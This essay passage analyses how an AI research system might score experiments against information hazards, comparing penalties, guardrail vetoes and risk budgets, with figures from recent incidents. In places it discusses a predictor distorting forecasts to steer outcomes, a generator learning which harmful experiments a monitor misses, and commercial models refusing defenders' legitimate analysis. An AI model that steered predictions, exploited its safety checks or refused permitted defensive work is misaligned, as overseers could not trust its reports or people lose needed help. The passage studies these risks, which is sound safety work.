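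But the charge has a loophole. Suppose a third experiment shows only whether the two questions have the same answer. Since the coating is equally likely to work or fail, a match is equally likely whether or not the technique works, so the result by itself reveals nothing about the technique. It provides 0.278 bits about the coating. But anyone who knows this result and then finds out whether the coating works will also know whether the technique does.

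| | Clean test | Joint test | Matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits about the coating | 0.531 | 1 | 0.278 |
| Bits about the technique | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Bits about the technique, for someone who already knows about the coating | 0 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

A system that updates its beliefs will detect the connection. After the matching test, its own clean test provides 0.358 bits about the coating and the same amount about the technique, so the charge now applies. Other laboratories that study coatings have no such charge. Hedman and colleagues give a similar example and suggest charging instead for $I(S;y\mid\theta)$, the quantity in the last row of the table. In their simulation with the hidden source, charging only for direct information about the sensitive coordinate sometimes linked the two coordinates more closely than charging nothing.

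The two questions are often related. Suppose the technique depends on a component that is stable with probability 0.5. If the component is stable, the technique works 40% of the time, and otherwise it never works. A perfect test of stability provides 1 bit about the component and 0.236 bits about the technique. Blurring the answer can reduce the leak but not remove it, since Asoodeh and colleagues prove that nobody can disclose anything about a yes/no fact without revealing something about a secret correlated with it. A $\beta$ above about 4.2 would rule out the test, even though the test does no harm, because it only moves the probability that the technique works to 0 or 0.4, and the hostile actor stays out in both cases.

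### When the useful question is the dangerous one

In the technique test, $S$ and $\theta$ are the same question, and the objective becomes

$$(1-\beta)\,I(\theta;y).$$

The system runs the perfect test, which provides the most bits, if $\beta$ is below 1, and runs no test if $\beta$ is above 1. At exactly 1, every experiment scores zero. A public test is worth $-6$ at a prior of 0.2 and $+5$ at a prior of 0.5, but no single value of $\beta$ makes the system refuse the test at 0.2 and run it at 0.5. Nor does any $\beta$ make the system prefer the coarser test, which is worth $+1$ at a prior of 0.2, to both the perfect test and no test.

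A cap does allow partial answers. With a limit of 0.236 bits, the system could run the coarser test. It could also hold a lottery, running the perfect test with probability 0.33, announcing whether it did, and publishing any result. Asoodeh and colleagues use a filter of this kind, which releases everything or nothing. The lottery reveals the same 0.236 bits on average, but it carries a third of the perfect test's expected harm and is worth about $-2$. The objective ranks the lottery and the coarser test equally.

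Mutual information is also an average, so it gives little weight to rare disasters. A perfect public test of a technique with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working reveals only 0.0015 bits on average, so almost any cap would allow the test, even if the technique would let the hostile actor do 100,000 units of harm. Erdemir and colleagues warn that a cap on mutual information doesn't necessarily stop someone from detecting the secret.

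In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) repeat an example of this problem from computer security. One system reveals a whole 64-bit password one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, while another always reveals the first nine bits. The second leaks more by mutual information, 9 bits to about 8.2, but an attacker who sees its output has almost no chance of guessing the password. They propose a different measure, "maximal leakage", based on the largest factor by which a result could raise an adversary's chance of guessing anything about the secret. A perfect test of a yes/no question then counts as one bit whatever the prior, so the penalty for the rare technique would no longer be close to zero.

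### The same price for good news and bad

The deeper objection is that the charge per bit is the same for good news as for bad news. At a prior of 0.5, learning that the technique works is as surprising as learning that it doesn't, so both results add the same amount to the charge. Replacing mutual information with maximal leakage wouldn't change that.

The charge is also the same if the two answers swap probabilities. A perfect test reveals 0.722 bits at a prior of 0.2 or 0.8. But a public test is worth $-6$ at 0.2 and $+2$ at 0.8, where the surprising result is the reassuring one.

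One remedy is to limit the beliefs a result may produce. Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, analyse rules under which every posterior about a sensitive matter must stay within a permitted set. They show that the most informative permitted disclosures about that matter use only the set's extreme points. If designers forbid any result that would raise the probability that the technique works above 0.4, the extreme points are 0 and 0.4, which are the posteriors of the coarser test. So this rule leads to the best test at a prior of 0.2. However, somebody has to choose the limit of 0.4, and the right limit depends on the hostile actor's payoffs. At a prior of 0.5, the rule can't be satisfied, even by running no experiment.

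Protecting only the bad news also requires withholding some of the good news. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (2017) defines a database guarantee that covers only sensitive records, but it has to hide which records are sensitive as well as their contents. A laboratory that never published a positive result would similarly have to withhold some negative ones. At a prior of 0.2, it would have to withhold three-eighths of them for silence to raise the probability only to 0.4. Readers would learn the same as from the coarser test, with silence in place of a pass, but the laboratory would hold the full result and could leak it.

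Another remedy is to state what the adversary wants. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) requires an explicit loss for breaches of privacy, so the analyst has to say which breaches matter most. *A Generalization of the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) suggests that someone willing to assume an eavesdropper's purpose can cap the eavesdropper's average gain. In the technique test, the public test is worth 1.2 to the hostile actor at a prior of 0.2 and 2 at a prior of 0.5. A cap of 1.5 would therefore permit the test at 0.2, which harms society, and forbid the test at 0.5, which helps it. Knowing the actor's motives is useful only if designers also work out how much his acts would harm everyone else, which requires the harm function they were trying to avoid.

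Defenders of the symmetric charge can reply that it is crude but doesn't depend on guessing motives. A wrong guess about the hostile actor's starting beliefs can make even the coarser test harmful. News that a technique fails can also do harm. At a prior of 0.5, a negative result saves the hostile actor the 4 units he would have spent on an attempt, and he may spend them on something that works.

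This reply is persuasive when a system has many ways to study a useful question and only some of them reveal anything about the dangerous one. A high $\beta$ then sacrifices little useful information, because the system can usually switch to an experiment that reveals less about the dangerous question, as it did with the coating. The reply is much weaker when the useful question is itself the dangerous one. The designers then have to decide whether anyone should learn the answer, and setting $\beta$ above or below 1 only records their decision.

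## The case for a veto outside the objective

With a veto, the system still scores experiments by the information they are expected to yield, but a separate rule forbids any experiment whose estimated hazard exceeds a limit. This lets designers decide openly whether anyone should learn the answer to a dangerous question.

### The Scientist AI

The "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) follows this plan. It is meant as an alternative to AI agents, which act in the world to reach goals. A Scientist AI builds theories that explain its data and answers questions with probabilities. It can also propose experiments for people to carry out or simulate, to distinguish between its theories.

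There are too many possible experiments to score one by one, so the design uses two neural networks. A generator proposes experiments, with a probability that rises with their expected information gain. An estimator predicts that gain, having learned to do so from simulations. For each training example, the system goes through these steps:

1. Draw a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the generator.
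2. Draw a relevant theory from those that the data support.
3. Draw a result that the experiment might give if that theory were true.
4. Compare how likely the result was under the theory with how likely it looked in advance, and take the logarithm of the ratio.

The estimator learns to predict this logarithm from the experiment's description alone, so its predictions should settle near the average, which is the expected information gain.

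If the generator proposed experiments in proportion to their bits, it would propose the perfect technique test (0.722 bits) about three times as often as the coarser test (0.236 bits), which does no harm. Nothing in the generator's training discourages this. To stop dangerous or unethical experiments, Bengio and colleagues use the Scientist AI a second time, as a guardrail. The guardrail takes a safety rule written in ordinary language and estimates the probability that a proposal would violate at least one plausible reading of it. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the proposal. The generator can then propose another experiment, such as the coarser test.

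### Comparing an answer with silence

A later paper makes the guardrail's rule exact. In the system that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe, a predictor estimates probabilities and ordinary code around it decides what to release. People first choose a harmful event $H$. Before releasing an answer, the outer code asks the predictor how likely $H$ is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the system stays silent. It compares the two on the scale of log-odds,

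$$\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and withholds the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\text{silence})\;\ge\;\alpha.$$

A difference of 1 means that the odds of $H$ have risen by a factor of about 2.7.

The same rule works for experiments if one compares running the experiment and publishing the result with not running it. In the technique test, let $H$ be a successful attempt by the hostile actor. At a prior of 0.2, a perfect public test raises the probability of $H$ from almost zero to 0.2, so any sensible limit would rule the test out. At a prior of 0.5, the probability is 0.5 with or without the test, so the test passes. The coarser test also passes, because the hostile actor makes no attempt whatever the result. The veto is right in all three cases, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how much harm a bit of information is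 worth. Like the harm function, it still needs a forecast of what the hostile actor will do.

The comparison has to be made before the experiment. Suppose a laboratory runs the test at a prior of 0.2 and applies the rule only to the result. It would release a negative result and withhold a positive one, so its silence would reveal a positive result. A predictor that accounted for this would rate silence as harmful as publication. The difference in log-odds would then be zero, so the rule would release the positive result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes withholding is the safe default, and that other settings need a separate analysis.

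### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The main argument for keeping harm out of the predictor's objective is that including it could make the predictor dishonest. Bengio and colleagues worry about "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Language models may pick up human drives as they learn to imitate people. Developers then reward them for answers that evaluators like, which can favour answers that influence people over true ones. A predictor rewarded for outcomes may therefore learn to distort its predictions to bring those outcomes about.

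Their remedy is a "disinterested" predictor, trained only to match the Bayesian posterior given a fixed body of data. Training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for the consequences of using its answers, even if those consequences are good. The predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, likens such a predictor to a scientist, who tries to predict the world, and contrasts it with an agent, which tries to change the world to get what it wants.

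Rewarding accuracy isn't enough to prevent steering, as an example in the 2026 paper helps to show. A marker moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system publishes a probability that the marker will move right, and any figure it publishes from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the actual probability. The system could make the marker drift to a chosen spot by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of that spot and 1/4 whenever it was to the right, and every forecast would still be accurate.

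Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to treat futures alike whenever its prior does. Left and right are mirror images here, so such a predictor can pull the marker towards a spot on the right only if it pulls equally hard towards the matching spot on the left. They acknowledge that it could still pull the marker towards the centre, which is its own mirror image.

Choosing experiments creates a similar incentive. With the hazard penalty and an exchange rate of 0.1 bits per unit of harm, the perfect test at a prior of 0.2 scores $0.722-1=-0.278$, so the system doesn't run it. If the predictor reported that the hostile actor would act only half the time after a positive result, the estimated harm would fall from 10 to 5 and the score would rise to 0.222. A predictor rewarded for the information its experiments produce would therefore gain by understating the harm, while one rewarded for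 avoiding harm would gain by exaggerating it, because this would prevent experiments that might cause harm. Neither a penalty nor a veto works if the harm estimates are biased like this.

### What the safety proof leaves out

Even honest training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, but Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability. They group predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the correct posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at the start of training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training can increase a group's share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most $C\times R$.

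They expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would take many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users to cause severe harm on a large scale. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$. The 1% is only illustrative, the theorem doesn't assume independence, and nobody can yet calculate $C$ or $R$ directly.

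A dangerous experimental result is a different kind of threat, because a single correct answer from the technique test is enough to do the damage. The paper explicitly excludes harm by people who misuse an honest predictor. It also excludes adversarial queries, deliberately skewed data, the safety of agents that use the predictor as a component, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing. Nor does the theorem establish that the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. If nothing in the data suggests that anyone would misuse a technique, an honest predictor will report a low risk and the guardrail will let the test through.

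Bengio and colleagues intend the guardrail to reduce misuse, but evidence that it would must come from outside this proof.

### Can the outer code charge a price?

The hazard penalty makes an experiment's score depend on its consequences, but it is compatible with a disinterested predictor because it is only arithmetic on predictions. The outer code can query the predictor for the results an experiment might give and the harm that would follow from each, then subtract the expected harm from the experiment's score and rank the candidates. None of this has to affect the predictor's training.

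In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues let the outer code veto or rank candidate outputs on safety grounds, provided that the criteria are explicit and people audit them. For example, if several forecasts would each come true once published, the code may choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of the harmful event. Their argument therefore limits how designers may train the predictor, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer a veto to a penalty in the score used to choose experiments.

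Even with the penalty in the outer code, a laboratory could accidentally select predictors for the consequences of their experiments if it tried several versions and kept the one whose experiments turned out best. The laboratory can, however, record what happened after an experiment and include that record in the data for a later training run, like any other observation.

If designers add the penalty to the experiment generator's reward, the generator will learn to propose experiments with low estimated harm, including some whose harm the predictor underestimates. The generator would then be trained to exploit the predictor's mistakes, even though the predictor's own training doesn't favor low estimates. It seems safer to train the generator on information gain alone and apply the penalty to its proposals afterwards, although this wastes some proposals. A veto needs the same precaution, because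 a generator that learns from which proposals pass will also learn which kinds of harmful experiments the veto misses.

### Chances, odds and costs

If both rules can go in the outer code, the choice between them depends on which experiments they allow. A limit on the probability of harm ignores how bad the harm would be. Suppose experiment X has a 20% chance of a result that does society 5 units of harm, and experiment Y has a 1% chance of a result that does 5,000. Each brings a benefit of 4 units.

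| | Experiment X | Experiment Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of a harmful result | 20% | 1% |
| Cost of a harmful result | 5 | 5,000 |
| Expected harm | 1 | 50 |
| Net value | +3 | −46 |
| Under a 5% limit on the chance of harm | rejected | allowed |
| Under a price on expected harm | allowed | rejected |
| Under a cap of 10 on expected harm | allowed | rejected |

The 5% limit gives the wrong result for both experiments. A cap on expected harm fixes this, because expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Like the hazard penalty, the cap should apply only to the increase in expected harm that the experiment causes. Otherwise, an existing threat could rule out every experiment.

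Defenders of a probability limit can reply that designers choose what counts as harmful. If designers count only losses of 1,000 or more, X has no chance of harm and a limit below 1% rules out Y. However, an experiment certain to lose 999 would also pass.

A limit on log-odds has a different weakness. With a limit of 1, the rule stops an experiment that raises the probability of $H$ from one in a million to one in 100,000, because the log-odds rise by 2.3. It allows an experiment that raises the probability from 10% to 20%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.81. If the harm from $H$ is 5,000, the first experiment adds an expected harm of 0.045 and the second adds 500.

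This happens because log-odds measure proportional changes when probabilities are small. That can be useful for a catastrophe that should almost never happen, since a tenfold rise may be a sign that an answer plays a real part in somebody's plan. Log-odds are a poor guide when the danger is already substantial. At a baseline of 50%, a log-odds limit of 1 would allow an experiment to raise the probability of $H$ to 73%. Multiplying the rise in probability by the cost again fixes this. A cap of 10 on the added expected harm would allow the rise to one in 100,000 but stop the rise from 10% to 20%.

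### Many small risks

A limit on each experiment can also let risks accumulate. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 independent experiments, each with a 4% chance of a harmful result. Every one of them passes a 5% limit, but the chance of at least one harmful result is

$$1-0.96^{20}\approx0.56.$$

Small rises in log-odds accumulate too. Ten releases that each raise the log-odds by 0.9 all stay under a limit of 1 per release, but together they multiply the odds by about 8,100. That would raise the probability of $H$ from one in a million to 0.8%.

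Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and set a second limit on the added risk from the whole deployment. They point out that meeting the limit on each release doesn't guarantee meeting the overall one, so designers have to check or assume that it does. They suggest dividing the overall limit among a fixed number of releases, or keeping a running budget, but leave the details to future work. For example, to keep the chance that at least one of 20 independent experiments causes harm at 5%, each experiment could have only about a 0.26% chance of causing harm.

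Twenty experiments that each have an independent 4% chance of a harmful result have a 56% chance of producing at least one, but they may still be worth running. If a harmful result does 50 units of harm and each experiment brings 4 units of benefit, the series has a total benefit of 80 and an expected harm of 40. If a harmful result does 5,000 units of harm, each experiment has an expected harm of 200, so subtracting expected harm from benefit would rule out even the first. This subtraction counts the harm each experiment is expected to add, so the series doesn't need a separate harm budget.

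Budgets also raise the question of what to spend them on. Suppose a laboratory may cause a total expected harm of 10 and has three candidates:

| | Benefit | Expected harm | Benefit per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Experiment B | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Experiment C | 20 | 4 | 5 |

If A comes up first, it uses the whole budget and brings a benefit of 40. B and C together would have brought a benefit of 50, with an expected harm of 9. The laboratory can find this better choice by subtracting 4.5 units of benefit for each unit of harm, which makes B and C worth running and A not. So a laboratory that wants to use its budget well ends up putting a weight on harm anyway.

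If benefit and harm are on the same scale, all three experiments are worth running, since each does far less harm than good. The budget rules out A, so society would forgo a net benefit of 30. Forgoing it makes sense only if some harms are too permanent to trade against benefits, or if nobody fully trusts the estimates.

### A veto together with a price

The strongest reason to add a veto to a penalty for expected harm is that a large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty. Suppose someone estimates the benefit of experiment Y at 60 instead of 4. Its expected harm is still 50, so a penalty alone would now allow it, while a cap of 10 on expected harm would still reject it. Rejecting Y loses society a net benefit of 10 if the estimate of 60 is right, but avoids a net loss of 46 if the true benefit is 4. The cap is worth having here if the chance that the benefit is 4 is more than $10/56$,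 or about 18%.

If an AI system scores experiments in bits, a rough exchange rate could easily make an experiment look 15 times as valuable as it is. But a veto that nobody may override will sometimes block important work. Under a cap of 10 on expected harm, an experiment with a reliable benefit of 1,000 and an expected harm of 11 fails, while one with a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 9 passes. Farquhar and colleagues had this sort of problem in mind when they called fixed rules less responsive than a charge.

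The two rules can cover different ranges. Below the cap, the system would use the price to weigh harm against benefit, and would reject the experiment whose benefit is only 1. Above the cap, the system would stop, and people would have to decide whether the case was exceptional.

Unlike a veto, a risk term in the objective can also favour experiments that make society safer, such as the test that is right 65% of the time at a prior of 0.5. The log-odds rule counts any fall in risk as zero, so it would allow that test but give the system no reason to choose it.

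### What screening does now

Current screening of AI research agents is much cruder than these rules. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a system in which language models think of a research idea, run experiments with software tools, write a paper and review it. An earlier monitor, SafeScientist, checked each stage and each tool use separately. SciTrace passes warnings from one stage to the next, and a language model examines the whole sequence of steps so far before the system uses a tool.

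SciTrace gives a proposed step 0.4 points if the underlying request is harmful, 0.4 if the steps together form a dangerous sequence, and up to 0.2 if the step is unsafe in itself. It blocks the step if the total is above 0.5, suggests a safer alternative if the total is from 0.4 to 0.5, and otherwise lets the step go ahead. A step that is unsafe only in itself gets at most 0.2 points, so it goes ahead.

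Swaminathan and colleagues tested SciTrace on risky tasks from six scientific fields, using four language models. Between 91% and 95% of tool uses were safe, about 14 percentage points more than with SafeScientist. With one of the models, SafeScientist approved every step of 80 tasks that were unsafe as a whole, and SciTrace flagged 63 of these. It did worst in information science, where it flagged 9 of 14. One sequence it missed combined ordinary database searches into sensitive profiles of employees.

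Lowering the limit for blocking a step from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the share of safe tool uses from 92.5% to 94.1%, but reduced the average quality score from 3.72 to 3.63 out of 5. These results come from models released in 2024, which are far weaker than current ones. GPT-4o, one of the four models tested, also judged what was safe, and in an informal check it agreed with people less well in physics and materials science than in biology and chemistry.

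SciTrace rates the request and the tools, not what a result would reveal to other people. It would presumably give the technique test the same score at a prior of 0.2 as at 0.5, although a public test is worth $-6$ at 0.2 and $+5$ at 0.5. It also has no risk budget. Its overall risk level is the highest warning so far, raised a step when certain kinds of danger occur together. This level resets with each project, so twenty projects with a small risk each would be rated no worse than one.

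People could make the decision instead. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding when AI safety researchers may withhold code, data or other material. A committee would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. Its members would have to state who could misuse the material and how, the likelihood and severity of the harm, and whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it. They would also have to state how much to disclose and when to reconsider the decision. They would sign a public log entry with their names, and anyone could appeal to a new committee in which at least half the members had taken no part in the original decision.

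Navaie puts the burden of proof on the committee and would refuse a restriction if it left any of these points unanswered. The Scientist AI's guardrail does the reverse, treating silence as the safe default. Named reviewers and a right of appeal would also suit the exceptional cases that people decide under a cap.

But this committee decides what to withhold once the research is done, not whether to run an experiment. In the technique test, publicly logging that a result was withheld could therefore reveal that it was positive, just as silence would.

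## Whether others would learn the result, and what they would do with it

Withholding a result protects society only for as long as hostile actors don't learn it some other way. In the technique test at a prior of 0.2, a test whose result stays secret is worth 4 to society, and a test with a public result is worth $-6$. Most real results fall somewhere in between. Let $q$ be the probability that a positive result reaches the hostile actor, whether he steals it, hears gossip or works it out from what society does next. A negative result does no harm if it gets out, so the test is worth

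$$4-0.2\times 50\,q=4-10q,$$

which is positive if $q$ is below 0.4. Two people who agree about the harm can therefore disagree about running the test simply because one trusts the laboratory to keep a secret and the other doesn't.

The result is more likely to leak as more people learn it. If each of them has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, then with 25 people $q$ is just under 0.4 and the test is worth almost nothing. With 35 people, $q$ is about 0.5 and the test is worth about $-1$.

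People can also reveal a secret by accident. In November 2026, Anthropic briefed several cryptographers on a new attack before publishing it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how one of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text, and it would let Hoskinson prove later that he had known the title, without revealing it in the meantime. Someone else then used two AI models to guess titles until one matched the hash, and a cryptographer could infer the main result from the title.

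### When somebody else would find it anyway

A common argument for running a risky experiment is that somebody else will soon do it anyway. Suppose there is a 40% chance that another laboratory will run the technique test and publish the result. Society would then get the full benefit and the full harm whatever this laboratory does, so this laboratory's decision matters only in the other 60% of cases. Its test is worth

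$$0.6\,(4-10q).$$

At $q=0.5$, the value changes from $-1$ to $-0.6$, and at $q=0.3$ it changes from $+1$ to $+0.6$. The chance of a rival's discovery shrinks the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, so it can't change the sign. Even if the chance were 99%, the test's value would be $-0.01$ at $q=0.5$. This chance makes the decision matter less to the laboratory, but it isn't a reason to run the test.

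If the other laboratory would keep its result secret too, the test looks worse under this argument. Suppose the other laboratory would share the answer with society but has its own leak probability of 0.5. A second test would bring no further benefit and raise the chance of a leak from 0.5 to 0.75, adding 2.5 to the expected harm. Averaged over both cases, this laboratory's test is worth $0.6\times(-1)-0.4\times2.5=-1.6$.

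The argument can also mislead a whole field. The heads of ten laboratories might each think there is a 90% chance that somebody else will run the test, and so put the expected loss from running it at only 0.1, which a little scientific credit would outweigh. If all ten run the test in secret and each has a 0.5 probability of a leak, a positive result is almost certain to get out, and society's expected loss is about 6. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore think researchers should ignore the chance that another group will publish and instead ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make.

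But a rival's plans change the sign of the test's value if running the test here would stop the rival from publishing. Without a test here, the 40% chance that the rival publishes has an expected value of $0.4\times(-6)=-2.4$. Suppose the rival would drop the question once this laboratory had the answer, perhaps under an agreement between them. A secret test here with $q=0.5$ is worth $-1$, so running it leaves society better off by $-1-(-2.4)=1.4$. If the rival would publish anyway, the test is again worth $-0.6$.

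The sign can also change if the hostile actor and society have different chances of learning the answer elsewhere. Let $a$ be the chance that the hostile actor would learn it anyway and $b$ the chance that society would. The test is then worth

$$4(1-b)-10q(1-a).$$

If there is a 40% chance that the hostile actor would find the answer himself and keep it secret, then $a=0.4$ and $b=0$, and the value at $q=0.5$ rises from $-1$ to $+1$. If there is instead a 40% chance that a discreet ally would give society the answer, then $a=0$ and $b=0.4$, and the value at $q=0.3$ falls from $+1$ to $-0.6$.

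Whether the hostile actor would find the answer himself depends largely on what a test costs him. At a prior of 0.2, a perfect test is worth 1.2 to him, so he will run his own if he can do it for less. Society then gains nothing by refusing to run the test, which is worth its full 4 even if the result becomes public. Cheap AI research makes it more likely that he will run his own. A saving as large as the one Jaffe and Sherburn measured would cut the cost of a test from 30 to 1, which is less than the test is worth to him.

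### Whom a disclosure helps

Even if everyone learns a result, it may help defenders more than attackers. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, how much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, through their own work or from one another, and whether they can use it. To use it, they have to notice the result, understand it and supply whatever else an attack needs.

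A result most helps people who have enough skill to apply it but not enough to discover it, a range called the "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on the kind of knowledge. If someone publishes a software flaw together with working attack code, people with very little skill can use it. If only a handful of scientists could have made a discovery, the zone includes almost everyone else who can apply it.

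Defenders also benefit only from what they didn't already know and are able to use. Their benefit then depends on how many more people start looking for a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to put in place. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send out the repair automatically. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publishing methods of uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse still, because a centrifuge design would have helped people build bombs without helping anyone build shelters.

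Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is more likely to help attackers than publishing software flaws is. AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which a software update can't fix. They don't count the other benefits of open science, so this isn't an overall case against publishing. They also don't say how much weight each factor should have, so it's hard to derive a number from their framework.

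### A race between attackers and defenders

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models some of these factors mathematically. In its scenario, a laboratory has built an AI model with both harmful and useful applications. The laboratory can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before releasing it to everyone, or publish its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), either with safeguards or with few restrictions.

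Three groups might use the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal it or find a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders use it to protect themselves and others, but many of them lack the adversaries' resources. The social welfare of policy $r$ is

$$W(r)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,[\,b_r(t)-H_r(t)\,]\,dt-I_r.$$

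Here $b_r(t)$ is the benefit at time $t$, $H_r(t)$ is the expected harm, and the discount rate $\rho$ gives less weight to later years. The last term, $I_r$, is a one-time loss that arises mainly because nobody can take back published weights. Harm rises with the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and with opportunistic misuse.

If the laboratory restricts access, adversaries find a substitute at a rate $\lambda_S$ and defenders at a rate $\lambda_D$. The main result is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when $\lambda_S > \lambda_D$. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so releasing an equally useful model at the start would have helped a larger share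 of defenders than of adversaries.

Release isn't necessarily better, because opportunistic attackers rarely find substitutes and so would gain almost the whole capability. Commey compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% with narrower ranges for the assumptions and rose to 32.3% with wider ones. These figures don't estimate how often each policy is right in practice, because Commey chose the ranges without data.

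Some evidence suggests that restrictions can hold defenders back. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with a model they ran themselves. This was a single incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

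The most useful part of the model for choosing experiments is its formula for a head start. If defenders put protection in place at a rate $\mu$, the chance that they do so before adversaries find a substitute and before a public release at time $\tau$ is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

With Commey's illustrative rates, including 2.5 a year for $\mu$, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\lambda_S$ is 4, it succeeds only 11% of the time, and giving defenders unlimited time would barely raise that chance.

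The same reasoning applies to the technique test. Suppose a positive result lets society start work on a free protection that makes the technique harmless, but the hostile actor always learns the result eventually. If the protection is ready first with probability $w$, the test is worth $4-10(1-w)$, which is positive if $w$ is above 0.6. With constant rates, $\mu$ must then be more than 1.5 times $\lambda_S$. So if secrets last 12 months on average, the protection must take less than 8 months on average.

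### Software flaws

Repairs should be easiest in software. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so most discoveries do little direct harm. But because the total has doubled, attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws, or about 1,400 in 2026.

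Repairs are not keeping up with discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public list of software flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% of the total had been fixed. Some of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to act on, but each one has to be kept secret until someone repairs the flaw.

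One such secret got out in October 2026. Researchers using AI models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). PHP released repairs on 21 October, but word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites could install the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass attacks (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

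As far as is known, the leak did fairly little harm in those five days, probably because a repair existed and site owners could protect themselves while they installed it. A laboratory in this field can accept a much higher $q$ than one whose result has no remedy. Relying on this would be risky for the thousands of flaws still unrepaired.

### Cryptography

The attack whose title leaked in November was the main result in a set of papers that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026. An internal Claude model had found results about lattice cryptography, a leading family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack requires a quantum computer and applies to certain structured lattices, the type used in several US standards. It shows that if designers scaled up these codes in a particular way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had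 believed.

Outside cryptographers estimated how much computation an attacker would need, to assess the danger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Attacks already known would need far fewer operations, and even those are well out of reach. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also remained confident in its standards. So hostile actors had no use for the attack when it became public.

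The papers were of some use to defenders. Other results in the set strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit. CIRG advised people to choose the highest security level they could, to combine codes based on different mathematics and to make their systems easy to change.

The attack could still do harm later. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon, although these might not make the standards any easier to break. Aaronson also sees no imminent danger but notes that researchers often speed up such impractical methods. A laboratory deciding whether to run an experiment should therefore count the harm from later work that its result makes possible, as well as the immediate harm from publication.

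On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported a separate set of discoveries, which affected some codes already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior British official confirmed a new and valid discovery the next day, but didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. If that's right, the actors to worry about are states, which are also the most likely to make the discovery themselves.

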